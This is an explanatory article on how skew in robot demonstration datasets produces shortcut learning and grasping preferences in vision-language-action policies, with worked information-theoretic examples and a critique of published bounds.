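# Dataset bias in robot grasping: how training images shape which objects learned policies pick and how they hold them

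## How robot arms learn to grasp from images

Robot arms learn to grasp from recorded examples that pair images of objects with either grasps that hold or the movements of an arm that a person steered through the task. Dataset bias occurs when these examples contain patterns that come from how people collected them and have nothing to do with the task, such as an object that demonstrators always picked up in one kitchen. A model trained on the examples can learn these patterns along with the skill, and they then influence which object the arm reaches for and how it grips that object.

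A policy is a trained model that turns camera images, and often an instruction, into arm movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran three general-purpose robot policies in SIMPLER, a simulator with realistic versions of the scenes from two robot datasets, Bridge and RT-1. When instructed to put the spoon on the towel, all three policies consistently picked up a coke can instead.

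The policies had been trained on demonstrations of the spoon task. Their training data combined many separately collected sub-datasets, and the spoon task appears in the one called Bridge, while the coke task appears only in RT-1. Instead of following the instruction, the policies carried out a task they had learned from elsewhere in the data. Xing and colleagues attribute the error to a reliance on visual cues over the text of the instruction. Understanding how a policy can develop this reliance requires knowing what these systems take as input, what they output and what their training rewards.

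### Networks that propose grasps

Robots learn to grasp in two main set-ups. In the older one, a neural network predicts only the grasp. It takes an image or a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points that a depth camera measures, and outputs one or more grasp poses, which specify where to put the gripper and how to turn it. Conventional software then uses inverse kinematics to compute the joint angles that bring the gripper to the pose, and a motion planner to find a path there.

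*Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes two usual ways to represent a grasp. The simpler is a rectangle drawn on the image, defined by five numbers: two for its centre, two for the gripper's width and height, and one for its angle to the horizontal. The fuller is a pose with six degrees of freedom (6-DoF), which gives a position and orientation in space, sometimes with an approach direction and a quality score.

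Networks also differ in how they arrive at a pose. Sampling methods generate candidate grasps and score each one so that the robot can carry out the best. Direct regression predicts good grasps from the whole scene at once. *Deep Learning Approaches to Grasp Synthesis* (2022), a review of 6-DoF methods, lists these two approaches alongside reinforcement learning and exemplar methods. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) is an early example of grasp planning learned from synthetic point clouds, with grasp quality measured by analytic metrics (formulas for how well a grasp should hold).

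Grasp datasets can contain many labeled grasps per image. According to Song and colleagues' survey, the Cornell dataset of 2011 has 8,019 grasps on 1,035 images, about eight per image, while GraspNet, from 2020, has roughly 1.2 billion on 97,280 images, or some 12,000 per image. Such dense labels show a network many acceptable ways to hold the same object, which should make it less likely to favor one grasp point. Neither dataset contains instructions, so a network trained on them finds where a gripper would hold, and another component has to decide which object the user meant. In one design that Song and colleagues describe, a pretrained grasp network generates candidate grasps and a language or vision-language model selects among them. An engineer can then check separately whether the choice of object or the choice of grasp was wrong.

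### Policies that imitate demonstrations

In the newer set-up, a single policy learns the whole behaviour, without a separate grasp stage, by imitating demonstrations. Each demonstration is a recording of one execution of a task. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark used in much of the research on dataset bias, a demonstration contains camera images, a language instruction and the change in the gripper's position and orientation at each step. Other datasets add joint positions, depth images or force readings. People produce many demonstrations by steering the arm themselves, which is called teleoperation, and scripts or trained policies produce others.

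Such a record contains the camera images and the arm's actions, but not the demonstrator's reason for reaching for the spoon. It also has no labels to indicate that the spoon's position matters and the tablecloth's pattern doesn't.

Training then amounts to predicting the demonstrator. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\big]$$

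where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ is what the robot's sensors record at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the "chunk" of movements that follows, over a horizon of $H$ steps. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. In words: adjust the weights until the policy gives the highest possible probability, averaged over the demonstrations, to the movements that the demonstrator actually made.

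The formula has no term for the reason behind a movement. Any feature of the input that helps predict what the demonstrator did next can raise the score, whether it is the position of the named object or the angle of the camera. If a scene contains a mug and a bowl, and the arm picks up the mug in every demonstration, the instruction adds no information to the picture. A policy that ignores the words can then score exactly as well as one that follows them. If the arm instead picks up the bowl in half of the demonstrations, a policy that ignores the words can at best give each choice a probability of one half, and it scores on average log 2 lower per choice than a policy that follows them. Only the second dataset favors the policy that follows the instruction. With the first, other features of training determine which policy emerges.

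Some policies are trained to minimise an error instead of maximising a probability, usually the squared or absolute difference between the predicted movement and the recorded one. The same argument applies, since using a cue that predicts the movement reduces the error. With squared error, the best prediction is the average of the recorded movements. If half the demonstrators took a pot by the left handle and half by the right, and nothing in the input distinguishes the cases, that average lies between the handles. Methods that represent a whole distribution of movements avoid this, and can also reproduce how often demonstrators chose each handle.

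### What a vision-language-action model takes in and puts out

Most of the recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to relate pictures to text, and training it further to output robot actions. Some authors use the term for any end-to-end model that maps images and language to actions.

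At each step a VLA receives the instruction, one or more camera images, and usually the robot's joint positions. It converts these inputs into tokens, the units a language model processes, and predicts a chunk of movements. The arm carries out some or all of the chunk, the cameras supply new images, and the policy predicts again. One complete test run of this kind is called a rollout.

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) represents each action for its models as seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. The range of each number is divided into 256 bins, and the models predict a bin much as a language model predicts a word. Other VLAs use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a smooth, continuous chunk of actions.

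In this format, a grasp is the part of the sequence in which the gripper comes down on something and closes. The output usually doesn't name an object, a grasp point or an approach direction, so a researcher has to infer them from how the gripper moves. π0.5 is a partial exception, because it first writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts movements that depend on that text.

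### The datasets and models that recur

The spoon and the coke can came from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded trajectories from 22 kinds of robot. O'Neill and colleagues assembled it from 60 existing datasets produced by 34 laboratories. They converted everything to one file format but did not align the camera positions or the coordinate frames in which the seven numbers apply, so the same numbers can produce very different motions on different robots. A policy that trains on the pool with only images and an instruction as input therefore has to infer from the picture which robot it is controlling. This requires some sensitivity to the arm, the camera and the surroundings, which becomes a bias problem when the same cues also determine which object the arm picks up.

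LIBERO is far smaller and more controlled, with 130 tasks and about 6,500 demonstrations on a simulated Franka Panda arm. The ten tasks in its LIBERO-Spatial suite all end with a bowl on a plate and differ in where the bowl starts, while the LIBERO-Goal suite keeps the scene fixed and mainly changes the goal given in the instruction. Researchers commonly fine-tune a policy on LIBERO's demonstrations (train an existing model further on them) and then test it on the same tasks. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Vision Overrides Language* that because this standard test stays within what the policy was trained on, a high score is weak evidence that the policy follows instructions.

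Four VLAs come up repeatedly:

- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, combines a pretrained vision-language model with a smaller set of weights, the "action expert", which generates movements by flow matching.
- π0.5 is its successor. Its training mixture includes about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in real homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase come from other sources, among them other robots and the web. Black and colleagues report that it can clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data.
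- OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and predicts its movements by direct regression.
- GR00T N1 is NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots. Xing and colleagues list it, with π0, among the policies that draw on Open X-Embodiment for pretraining.

### Bias, shortcut and preference

Xing and colleagues divide the features of a situation into two sets. Task-relevant factors, such as the instruction and the position of the object it names, should determine the robot's action. Task-irrelevant factors, such as the background or the camera angle, should not affect it. When the two sets do not vary independently in the training data, a task-irrelevant factor can become correlated with the right action. The correlation is spurious if it does not hold elsewhere. A policy takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation instead of the features that define the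 task.

Dataset bias and spurious correlations are thus properties of the data, while a shortcut is a property of the trained policy. The data can contain a correlation that the policy doesn't learn to rely on. If the policy does rely on it, the shortcut may go unnoticed until someone tests the policy out of distribution, on combinations of factors absent from training, such as the familiar camera angle with the other object's instruction.

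A grasping preference is a robot arm's systematic tendency to choose certain objects, grasp points, approach directions or hands when the task leaves the choice open or demands a different one. Shortcuts produce some preferences, but others have simpler origins. If every demonstrator lifted mugs by the handle, a policy that imitates them well will do the same without relying on any irrelevant factor.

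Many learned preferences are harmless. An arm that always takes a box from the left has copied a person's habit, which doesn't matter if the box ends up where it should. Whether a habit matters depends on the object and the surroundings. This one becomes a fault when a wall blocks the left side, or when the object is a knife, which the arm should take by the handle. Evaluations should allow for this, because a test that counted every departure from an even spread of grasps as bias would mostly record harmless habits.

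A policy has much less freedom in choosing an object than in choosing how to grasp it. Once the instruction names the spoon, every other object is wrong, however secure the grasp. Fang and colleagues document this kind of error in π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. When given a feasible instruction with little or no training behind it in that scene, the policies often carried out the task they had been trained on there or went for an object that was frequent in training. This error is harder to notice from the motion alone than a failed grasp, since the arm moves as competently as usual but ends up holding the wrong object.

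## How skew enters the training data

A policy that reaches for the object that appeared in a similar scene during training reproduces an association that nobody meant to teach. The association usually forms during data collection, when people make practical decisions such as where to put the camera.

### What each stage of collection fixes

Laboratories mostly record with the robot they own, in the rooms they have, using objects that fit the gripper. O'Neill and colleagues report that the Franka arm is the most common robot in Open X-Embodiment and also dominates the count of distinct scenes, so the other robots appear in fewer surroundings. Some actions are also much more common than others. *RoboBrain* (2025), a model for planning robot tasks, draws on 23 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, with 102 scenes and 132 types of elementary action, of which "pick", "move", "reach", "lift" and "place"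 occur most often. Its developers consider this distribution reasonable because real robots do such tasks frequently. A policy does need many examples of picking, but a frequent action becomes a risk when it always appears with the same few objects or rooms.

A camera on a stand tends to stay in place for hundreds of demonstrations, and Xing and colleagues count viewpoints and scenes among the factors that collectors struggle to vary between episodes. Within a single dataset, a constant camera does little harm, because a view that never changes carries no information about which task is under way. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately limits the variety of scenes and camera positions in its simulated benchmark to reduce the resources needed for training.

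Pooling datasets can create a harmful link between viewpoint and task that none of them contains alone. Suppose one laboratory films only drawers, always from the left, while another films only cups, always from the right. In the combined data, a policy can tell drawer tasks from cup tasks by the viewpoint alone, so it can use the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

Collectors also draw up a list of tasks in advance, and the list is often short. Xing and colleagues examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment that earlier developers had selected for quality and used to train several policies. Most contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, but all 27 together contain 182,158, so a few sub-datasets must supply nearly all the variety. Only 165 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 possible pairs of sub-datasets (3.7%) share any task. These counts equate a task with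 its instruction, so two wordings of the same job probably count as two tasks, and the arms' actual work probably overlaps more. Even so, the training data rarely include the same instruction in two laboratories' surroundings.

Recording can take weeks, and the surroundings may change during that time. Whether such changes do damage depends on what else changes with them, as three sub-datasets described by Xing and colleagues show. In Language Table, the lighting shifts occasionally, which splits the images into separate groups, but the shifts are unrelated to the task. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, human activity altered the background at the same times as the tasks changed, which accidentally linked the two. The link is strongest in CMU Stretch, where the scenes have nothing in common and each has its own tasks.

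The habits of the person steering the arm also skew the data. An operator who sits to the robot's right may find it easier to approach from that side, and one who has recorded the same task fifty times has probably settled into a single way of doing it. If different people record the kitchen and the office, their habits also become linked to those rooms. Xing and colleagues could not measure this kind of skew because annotating target positions and possible grasps across so much data is too hard.

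Software-generated demonstrations can also have systematic patterns, much as human demonstrations reflect habits. MimicGen, which Wilcox and colleagues build on, adapts the motions from a small number of human demonstrations to new object positions in simulation. When the new position is far from the old one, the unmodified version produces sweeping detours. In a test with one task, choosing a better starting point for each motion shortened the average trajectory by about a fifth. Wilcox and colleagues also recombine pieces of demonstrations, which gave them data for over 800 tasks from human recordings of 80. One demonstrator's habit can therefore spread to many tasks that nobody demonstrated.

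### What discarding failures does

Collectors usually keep only the attempts that succeeded, since a policy that imitates failures learns to fail. This also changes the mix of situations in the data. Let $p(x)$ be the share of attempts that start from situation $x$, $s(x)$ the success rate there and $\bar{s}$ the success rate overall. The share of $x$ in the retained data is then

$$p(x\mid\text{kept}) = p(x)\,\frac{s(x)}{\bar{s}}$$

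Keeping only successful attempts can skew a dataset toward easier situations. If half the attempts start with a cup close to the robot and half with it far away, and 90% of the near attempts and 60% of the far ones succeed, then 60% of the kept demonstrations show a near cup. The dataset then has fewer examples of the harder situation, where the policy could benefit from more.

MimicGen selects this way automatically. It sets up a scene, tries to solve the task with an adapted motion, and moves on to a new scene when it runs out of retries. The retries reduce the effect. With three independent tries per scene, near cups in the example would yield a demonstration 99.9% of the time and far cups 93.6%, so near cups would make up only about 52% of the data.

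Wilcox and colleagues checked how much of this skew remained in their single-arm dataset, which has 100 demonstrations for each of 70 tasks. They divided the target objects' starting area into tiles and compared how often objects appeared in each tile in the finished data with how often the simulator had placed them there before generation. Objects were somewhat overrepresented in the lower right and somewhat underrepresented in the upper left, but no tile deviated by more than about 15%.

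An imbalance of that size is small compared with the all-or-nothing pairings in pooled real data. But the check covers only the target's position and only the one-armed robot. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that MimicGen performs poorly in dense clutter, so crowded layouts may have dropped out of the data at a higher rate. Their changes to the software also raised its success rate, so the original version could leave a stronger skew. The comparison also requires knowing where the failed attempts started. A simulator can log this, but a laboratory that deletes a real robot's failures without recording how they began cannot make the comparison.

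### Why the records hide the skew

A researcher looking for these correlations needs to know what varied between demonstrations besides the task. Records typically include the instruction but rarely the camera angle, table layout or operator's identity. O'Neill and colleagues described the variety in Open X-Embodiment by counting scenes from the datasets' metadata and then analyzing the language annotations. But an instruction such as "pick up the mug" doesn't record that a kettle stood beside the mug in every demonstration.

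Wilcox and colleagues say that many of the instructions in DROID, a large dataset of real-robot demonstrations, are inaccurate. They add that its coverage is opaque, so it is difficult to design a test situation that is certain to be missing from the training data. Setting aside some demonstrations for validation doesn't expose the problem either, because they usually come from the same rooms, cameras and operators as the rest.

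### Naming the dataset

Images contain traces of the dataset they came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of twelve datasets an image belonged to. If the datasets had all sampled the visual world fairly, the classifier would have scored little better than the 8% expected from guessing. With 1,000 training images from each dataset, it reached 39%, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added more. On cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it reached 61%, against 20% by chance. One dataset over-represented side views, and another over-represented racing cars.

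These differences affected recognition. Car classifiers scored 53.4% on average on test images from the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on images from the others. Torralba and Efros listed four likely causes, which have close parallels in robot data. Selection bias comes from which pictures enter a collection, much as a laboratory's choice of rooms and objects shapes robot data. Capture bias is the tendency to frame objects alike, and its parallel is how the laboratory mounts its camera. Label bias arises when people use different words for the same thing, as they also do when instructing robots. Negative-set bias concerns the examples of everything that is not the target. For a robot, these would be the objects on the table that demonstrators never pick up.

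Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three far larger collections from the web. Their network identified which collection a new image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, and even a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. As a control, they divided a single dataset into arbitrary parts. The network could only memorise which image belonged to which part, and this stopped working as the number of images grew.

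Researchers disagree about what such classifiers detect. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) attribute much of the classifiers' accuracy to the images' original resolution, which leaves faint traces when the images are resized to one format. In their experiments, networks could use these traces even in computer-generated images without meaningful content. Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped images without using the dataset labels, relying on features from DINOv2, a pretrained network whose training discourages it from encoding changes of scale. The groups matched the datasets barely better than chance.

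For web photographs, this weakens the claim that the collections differ much in content. It is less reassuring for robots, because a policy that can recognise a laboratory by its tablecloth can also recognise it by traces of its camera's resolution. Grouping images without labels is also a lenient test, since it responds mainly to the largest differences between them. Liu and He reached 78% accuracy by training a single layer on features that another network had learned without dataset labels. Policy training resembles that set-up more closely, since it favours any distinction that helps predict the recorded actions.

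### Diversity and overlap in Open X-Embodiment

Xing and colleagues compared images directly instead of training a classifier. They took the first frame of each episode, since later frames usually differ little from it, and converted it into a vector of features with two pretrained networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. They scaled the vectors to length one, so the squared distance between two of them is 0 if they are identical and can never exceed 4. Both of their scores rest on the similarity $k$ of two images:

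$$k(a,b)=\exp\left(-t\,\lVert a-b\rVert^{2}\right)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the vectors of the two images, and $\lVert a-b\rVert^{2}$ is their squared distance. The exponential turns distance into similarity, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The temperature $t$ sets how fast it falls. At $t=20$, a squared distance of 0.1 still gives a similarity of 0.14, while 0.5 gives less than 0.0001. The diversity of a sub-dataset $D_i$ is 1 divided by the average similarity of two images drawn at random from it:

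$$\text{diversity}(D_i)=\frac{1}{\operatorname{avg}_{a,b\in D_i}\,k(a,b)}$$

The score is roughly a count of distinct-looking first frames, and it is high when few pairs look alike. For example, if the images fell into ten equally common groups, identical within each group and far apart between groups, the score would be about 10.

The disparity score applies the same idea to pairs of images from different sub-datasets:

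$$\text{disparity}=\left(\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\;\operatorname{avg}_{a\in D_i,\;b\in D_j}\,k(a,b)\right)^{-1}$$

Here $m$ is the number of sub-datasets, and the sum runs over all $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different sub-datasets, or 702 pairs for 27 sub-datasets. The expression is therefore 1 divided by the average similarity between them, so it is high when images from different sub-datasets seldom resemble one another.

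At $t=20$, all the sub-datasets scored well below the collections that Xing and colleagues chose for comparison, among them ImageNet, COCO and LAION-400M. Even DROID, whose collectors aimed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The score grows exponentially with squared distance, so these gaps sound larger than they are. If all pairs within a dataset were equally far apart, a thousandfold difference in the score would correspond to a difference of only 0.35 in squared distance. Web photographs are also a severe standard for datasets of robot arms working at indoor tables, and one of the comparison collections consists of pictures of plant and animal species. A low score by this standard does not prove that a sub-dataset is too narrow for its purpose.

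The lack of overlap is more informative. Xing and colleagues plotted the features with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a two-dimensional map. The comparison collections intermingle, whereas the robot sub-datasets form separate clusters, and some split into several. The robot data has a higher disparity score than the comparison collections at high temperatures, where only close resemblance counts, but a lower one at low temperatures. Xing and colleagues explain that tabletop scenes all look somewhat alike, which limits how far apart two images can be, but the sub-datasets differ enough that near matches between them are rare. For a policy, this shortage of near matches matters more than the general resemblance, because near matches would make it harder to tell which sub-dataset an image belongs to.

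The map is also relevant to the dispute about resolution. Xing and colleagues took some of their features from DINOv2, and Saleknia and Sabokrou found almost no separation between web collections using that network. The robot sub-datasets stay apart on the map, which suggests real differences in what the cameras saw. But the other features came from SigLIP, and Saleknia and Sabokrou cite evidence that networks of its type can retain more traces of image processing, so resolution may still contribute to the separation.

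The sub-datasets share few instructions, but their text features are closer together than those of the comparison datasets because skills such as pick-and-place recur across sub-datasets. The sub-datasets therefore differ more visually than in language, which Xing and colleagues suspect is why policies rely on visual cues.

*ReSteer* (2026) reports the closest robot counterpart to the name-the-dataset test. A linear classifier was trained to predict the task from a policy's internal encoding of the camera images, recorded during rollouts, without the instruction. It succeeded even when irrelevant details varied considerably, so the policy could in principle work out its task without reading the instruction. But the arm was already at work in these rollouts, and a gripper halfway to the mug reveals the task, so only the earliest frames can show how well the task can be predicted from the scene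 alone.

### Recording people instead of robots

Xing and colleagues note that the developers of π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoid the pooled Open X-Embodiment data and rely instead on collections that deliberately vary some factors while holding others fixed. Such data are scarce, though. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in 2026 that ABC-130K, the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks, contains only 3,500 hours of demonstrations.

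Many startups are trying to fill the gap by recording people. One, Shift, offered to clean New York apartments for free and had its cleaners wear caps with cameras under the brims. Other companies pay workers to do everyday tasks in gloves or exoskeletons that force them to move as a robot would. Handheld grippers, which are like tongs with a camera attached, serve a similar purpose.

These recordings should weaken the link between a place and a fixed camera, because a cleaner works in many homes and a camera on a cap moves with the wearer's head. But people tend to look at an object before they reach for it, so the target will often sit near the middle of the picture, and a policy could learn to pick whatever is central. This cue, which a camera on a stand doesn't provide, would fail on a robot whose camera doesn't turn towards the named object. A camera on a handheld gripper poses a similar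 problem, because the person has usually chosen the object before the gripper starts to approach it.

Recording more homes probably won't remove the links between rooms and tasks, since people scrub toilets in bathrooms. Selection bias comes from which people accept an offer of free cleaning rather than from which rooms a laboratory has, and the recordings reflect the habits of paid workers repeating the same chores rather than those of a robot operator. Bare hands can also hold things in ways that a two-fingered gripper can't, a mismatch that handheld grippers avoid. These are all inferences from how people make the recordings, and confirming them would take measurements like those for Open X-Embodiment.

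Large-scale simulation shifts the skew from rooms and viewpoints to the choice of objects. Understanding AI describes how researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of robot demonstrations in 94,200 simulated environments, varying the cameras as well. They used only rigid and jointed objects because simulators don't yet reproduce cloth, rope or food well enough, so a policy trained only on these data gets no practice picking up soft items such as towels.

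## How training turns a correlation into a preference

A policy can learn to choose objects by the camera angle only if the angle predicted the right object in its training data. Xing and colleagues express this condition in terms of probabilities. They write $u$ for the task-relevant factors and $v$ for the task-irrelevant ones, and treat each observation as the product of both. By definition only $u$ affects the right action $a$, so $p(a\mid u,v)=p(a\mid u)$. A shortcut becomes possible when the two kinds of factor depend on each other in the training data:

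$$p_{\text{train}}(u,v)\neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$$

The irrelevant factors $v$ then carry information about the relevant factors $u$, and so about the action. A policy has taken the shortcut if its actions change when $v$ changes and $u$ stays the same. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the absence of any such change causal invariance.

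Whether a policy uses $v$ depends on how much $v$ reveals about $u$ and how easily the network can extract each. When one camera angle always goes with one object, reading the angle scores as well as reading $u$. When the angle predicts the object only most of the time, reading $u$ scores better, but a network may still settle on the angle if the angle is much easier to extract.

### Sub-datasets with nothing in common

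Xing and colleagues measure how much $v$ reveals in bits. One bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. The entropy $H(u)$ is the average number of bits it takes to identify the value of $u$: 0 if $u$ never varies, 2 if it has four equally likely values. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits about $u$ that someone gains by seeing $v$. To compare datasets that differ in variety, they divide it by the average of the two entropies:

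$$\bar{I}(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

The result is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

Now suppose that two laboratories contribute equally many demonstrations and have no object position and no viewpoint in common. Within each laboratory's set, position and viewpoint vary independently. Identifying the position in a random demonstration takes one bit to settle which set it came from, plus the average entropy within the sets:

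$$H(u)=1+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(u_1)+H(u_2)\big]$$

The same holds for $H(v)$. Seeing the viewpoint reveals the set with certainty and nothing further about the position, so $I(u,v)$ is exactly one bit. Substituting these values gives the first of Xing and colleagues' two propositions:

$$\bar{I}(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

If each set has a single position and a single viewpoint, all four entropies are 0 and the score is 1. If each set has four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and the score falls to 1/3.

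More variety within each set lowers the score because the denominator grows. The viewpoint provides one bit in both cases, namely which laboratory recorded the demonstration. But with four positions in each set, a policy needs three bits to locate the object. It has to get the other two from the object's appearance in the image, and once it can locate the object fully that way, it no longer needs the viewpoint for the first.

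Adding more sub-datasets of the same kind strengthens the correlation between viewpoint and position. With $m$ equally large sets that share nothing, the viewpoint gives $\log_2 m$ bits of information about the position. If each set still has four positions and four viewpoints, the score rises from 0.33 with 2 sets to 0.70 with 27, the number that Xing and colleagues examined in Open X-Embodiment. This agrees with their warning that adding data with the same fragmented structure can harm generalization.

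### Sub-datasets that overlap

The second proposition covers sub-datasets that share some positions or viewpoints. Xing and colleagues add up how often the shared values occur in each set:

$$S=\sum_{\text{shared }u}\big[p_{u_1}(u)+p_{u_2}(u)\big]+\sum_{\text{shared }v}\big[p_{v_1}(v)+p_{v_2}(v)\big]$$

They then state an upper bound, which simplifies to

$$\bar{I}(u,v)\le\frac{4-S}{C+4-S}$$

The bound equals the earlier result when the sets share nothing ($S = 0$) and is 0 when they share everything ($S = 4$). Suppose each set again has four equally likely values of each factor, two of which also occur in the other set. Then $S$ is 2 and the bound is 0.2, while the actual score is 0.1.

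The bound fails when the sets share values but use them at different rates. Suppose both laboratories use the same two positions and two viewpoints. In the first laboratory, position A and viewpoint A each occur in 90% of the demonstrations, independently of each other. In the second, each occurs in 10%, again independently. The sets share every value, so $S$ is 4 and the bound is 0. Yet in the pooled data, position A appears with viewpoint A in 41% of the demonstrations and position B with viewpoint B in another 41%, while each mismatched pair accounts for 9%. Someone who guessed the position from the viewpoint would be right 82% of the time. The mutual information is about 0.32 bits, and the normalized score is also 0.32 because each factor has an entropy of one bit.

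The error is in a step of the proof that sets the contribution of all shared values to zero. For a position that occurs in both sets and a viewpoint that occurs only in the first, that contribution depends on the logarithm of

$$\frac{2\,p_{u_1}(u)}{p_{u_1}(u)+p_{u_2}(u)}$$

The logarithm is zero only if the position is equally frequent in both sets. The proposition holds if we also assume that every shared value occurs equally often in both. Overlap still generally weakens the correlation, since the score in the example would be about 0.68 if the two laboratories shared no positions or viewpoints. For data collection, this means that using the same mug in two laboratories can break a link only if both use it at similar rates.

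### What a policy loses by ignoring the instruction

The same reasoning applies to the image and the instruction. Fang and colleagues split a policy's choice of action $a$, given an image $o$ and an instruction $\ell$, into two factors:

$$P(a\mid o,\ell)\;\propto\;P(a\mid o)\cdot P(\ell\mid a,o)$$

The first factor is how likely the action is given the image alone, and the second is how well the action fits the instruction. A network doesn't compute them separately, but the formula shows how a strong bias toward one action can outweigh a weak response to the instruction. Suppose demonstrators in one kitchen picked up the mug 95 times and the bowl 5 times, and someone now asks for the bowl. If the policy has learned only that reaching for the bowl fits this request ten times better than reaching for the mug, the odds are $0.95\times 1$ for the mug against $0.05\times 10$ for the bowl. The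 arm will reach for the mug about two times in three.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, write the relation as an equation by dividing the right-hand side by $P(\ell\mid o)$, the probability of the instruction given the image. When the image alone predicts the instruction, this probability and $P(\ell\mid a,o)$ are both close to 1 for the actions in the data. They cancel, which leaves $P(a\mid o)$, a policy that ignores language. Lian and colleagues call this information collapse and describe it with a bound:

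$$I(\ell;a\mid o)\le H(\ell\mid o)$$

The left side is the average score, in bits, that the best possible policy loses if it cannot read the instruction. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains once the image is known. The bound is zero with one task per scene, one bit with two equally common tasks, and 0.29 bits with the 95 to 5 split.

The bound limits how much training rewards a policy for depending on the instruction beyond what the image already gives. A vision-language model that already links words to objects could keep that link through training that doesn't reward it. Lian and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a vanishing bound prevents a policy from learning any such dependence.

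The instruction also becomes less useful for predicting actions as a demonstration proceeds, because the arm's movement soon reveals the task. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that all the image-action pairs in a trajectory share a single instruction, so a trajectory of $T$ steps offers at least $T$ times as much variety in images and actions as in language.

Lian and colleagues trained a policy on images alone to measure how well it could perform without language. On 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. On the LIBERO benchmark's Spatial, Object and Long suites, where each scene has one task, it succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of attempts. On the Goal suite, where several tasks share a scene, its success rate fell to 9.8%, while the model with instructions reached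 97.4%.

These figures show that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a policy trained with instructions uses it. In Lian and colleagues' third experiment, the image-only model trained on two real-robot datasets had an action error of 0.13. They call this comparable to the full model's 0.08, though it is about 60% higher. In a simulator that looked different from the training images, the image-only model almost never succeeded. A model of the same design with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time, so it had learned a good deal that the image-only model had not.

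Fang and colleagues tested policies that had been trained with instructions, but removed the instructions at test time. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of attempts, π0.5 in 51.7% and π0 in 18.5%. The three policies learned from the same benchmark, yet they relied on the image to very different degrees. Part of the gap may reflect how each policy responds to a missing instruction, an unfamiliar input.

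### Why the easier cue tends to win

When two cues predict the action equally well, which one a network uses depends on its own tendencies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They generated classification data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut feature, then amplified the shortcut in the input. With enough amplification, networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

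They then turned the two features into the colors of a circle and a square. A standard image network favored the color of the larger shape even when that color was the less reliable predictor. In a robot's camera image, the tablecloth and the wall cover far more pixels than the mug, so a policy with a similar tendency would favor the background.

For robot data, Xing and colleagues attribute the preference to the distance between sub-datasets. In the linear model they analyze, all weights start at zero, and the first adjustment to each factor's weight is proportional to how strongly that factor varies with the action. A factor whose values lie far apart therefore gets a larger adjustment. The sub-datasets in Open X-Embodiment lie farther apart in images than in language, so by their argument a policy trained on them should prefer visual cues.

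Suppose a linear model predicts a robot's action from the object's position, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the camera's viewpoint, which is $+3$ or $-3$. The correct action is $+1$ or $-1$, and all three always share a sign in training. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, gives the position a weight of 0.1 and the viewpoint a weight of 0.3. The model fits the training data perfectly, since $0.1+0.9=1$. But if a test pairs position $+1$ with viewpoint $-3$, the output is $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, which is close to $-1$ when the correct action is $+1$.

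Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found linear models relatively unbiased and saw a clear bias only after adding a nonlinear layer. The results differ because their two features were only partly correlated, so a single set of linear weights fit best and the features' scale didn't matter. In the example above, many sets of weights fit equally well, and scale determines which one training reaches. A linear argument can therefore explain shortcuts when two factors are perfectly paired, but explaining why a policy prefers a less reliable cue requires the nonlinearity of real networks.

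The inputs to a VLA are also unbalanced. Fang and colleagues note that an instruction usually takes up dozens of tokens and the images hundreds or thousands, which could leave the text with little influence on the model's output. But a network can learn to give a single token a great deal of weight, so the token counts alone don't show that this happens.

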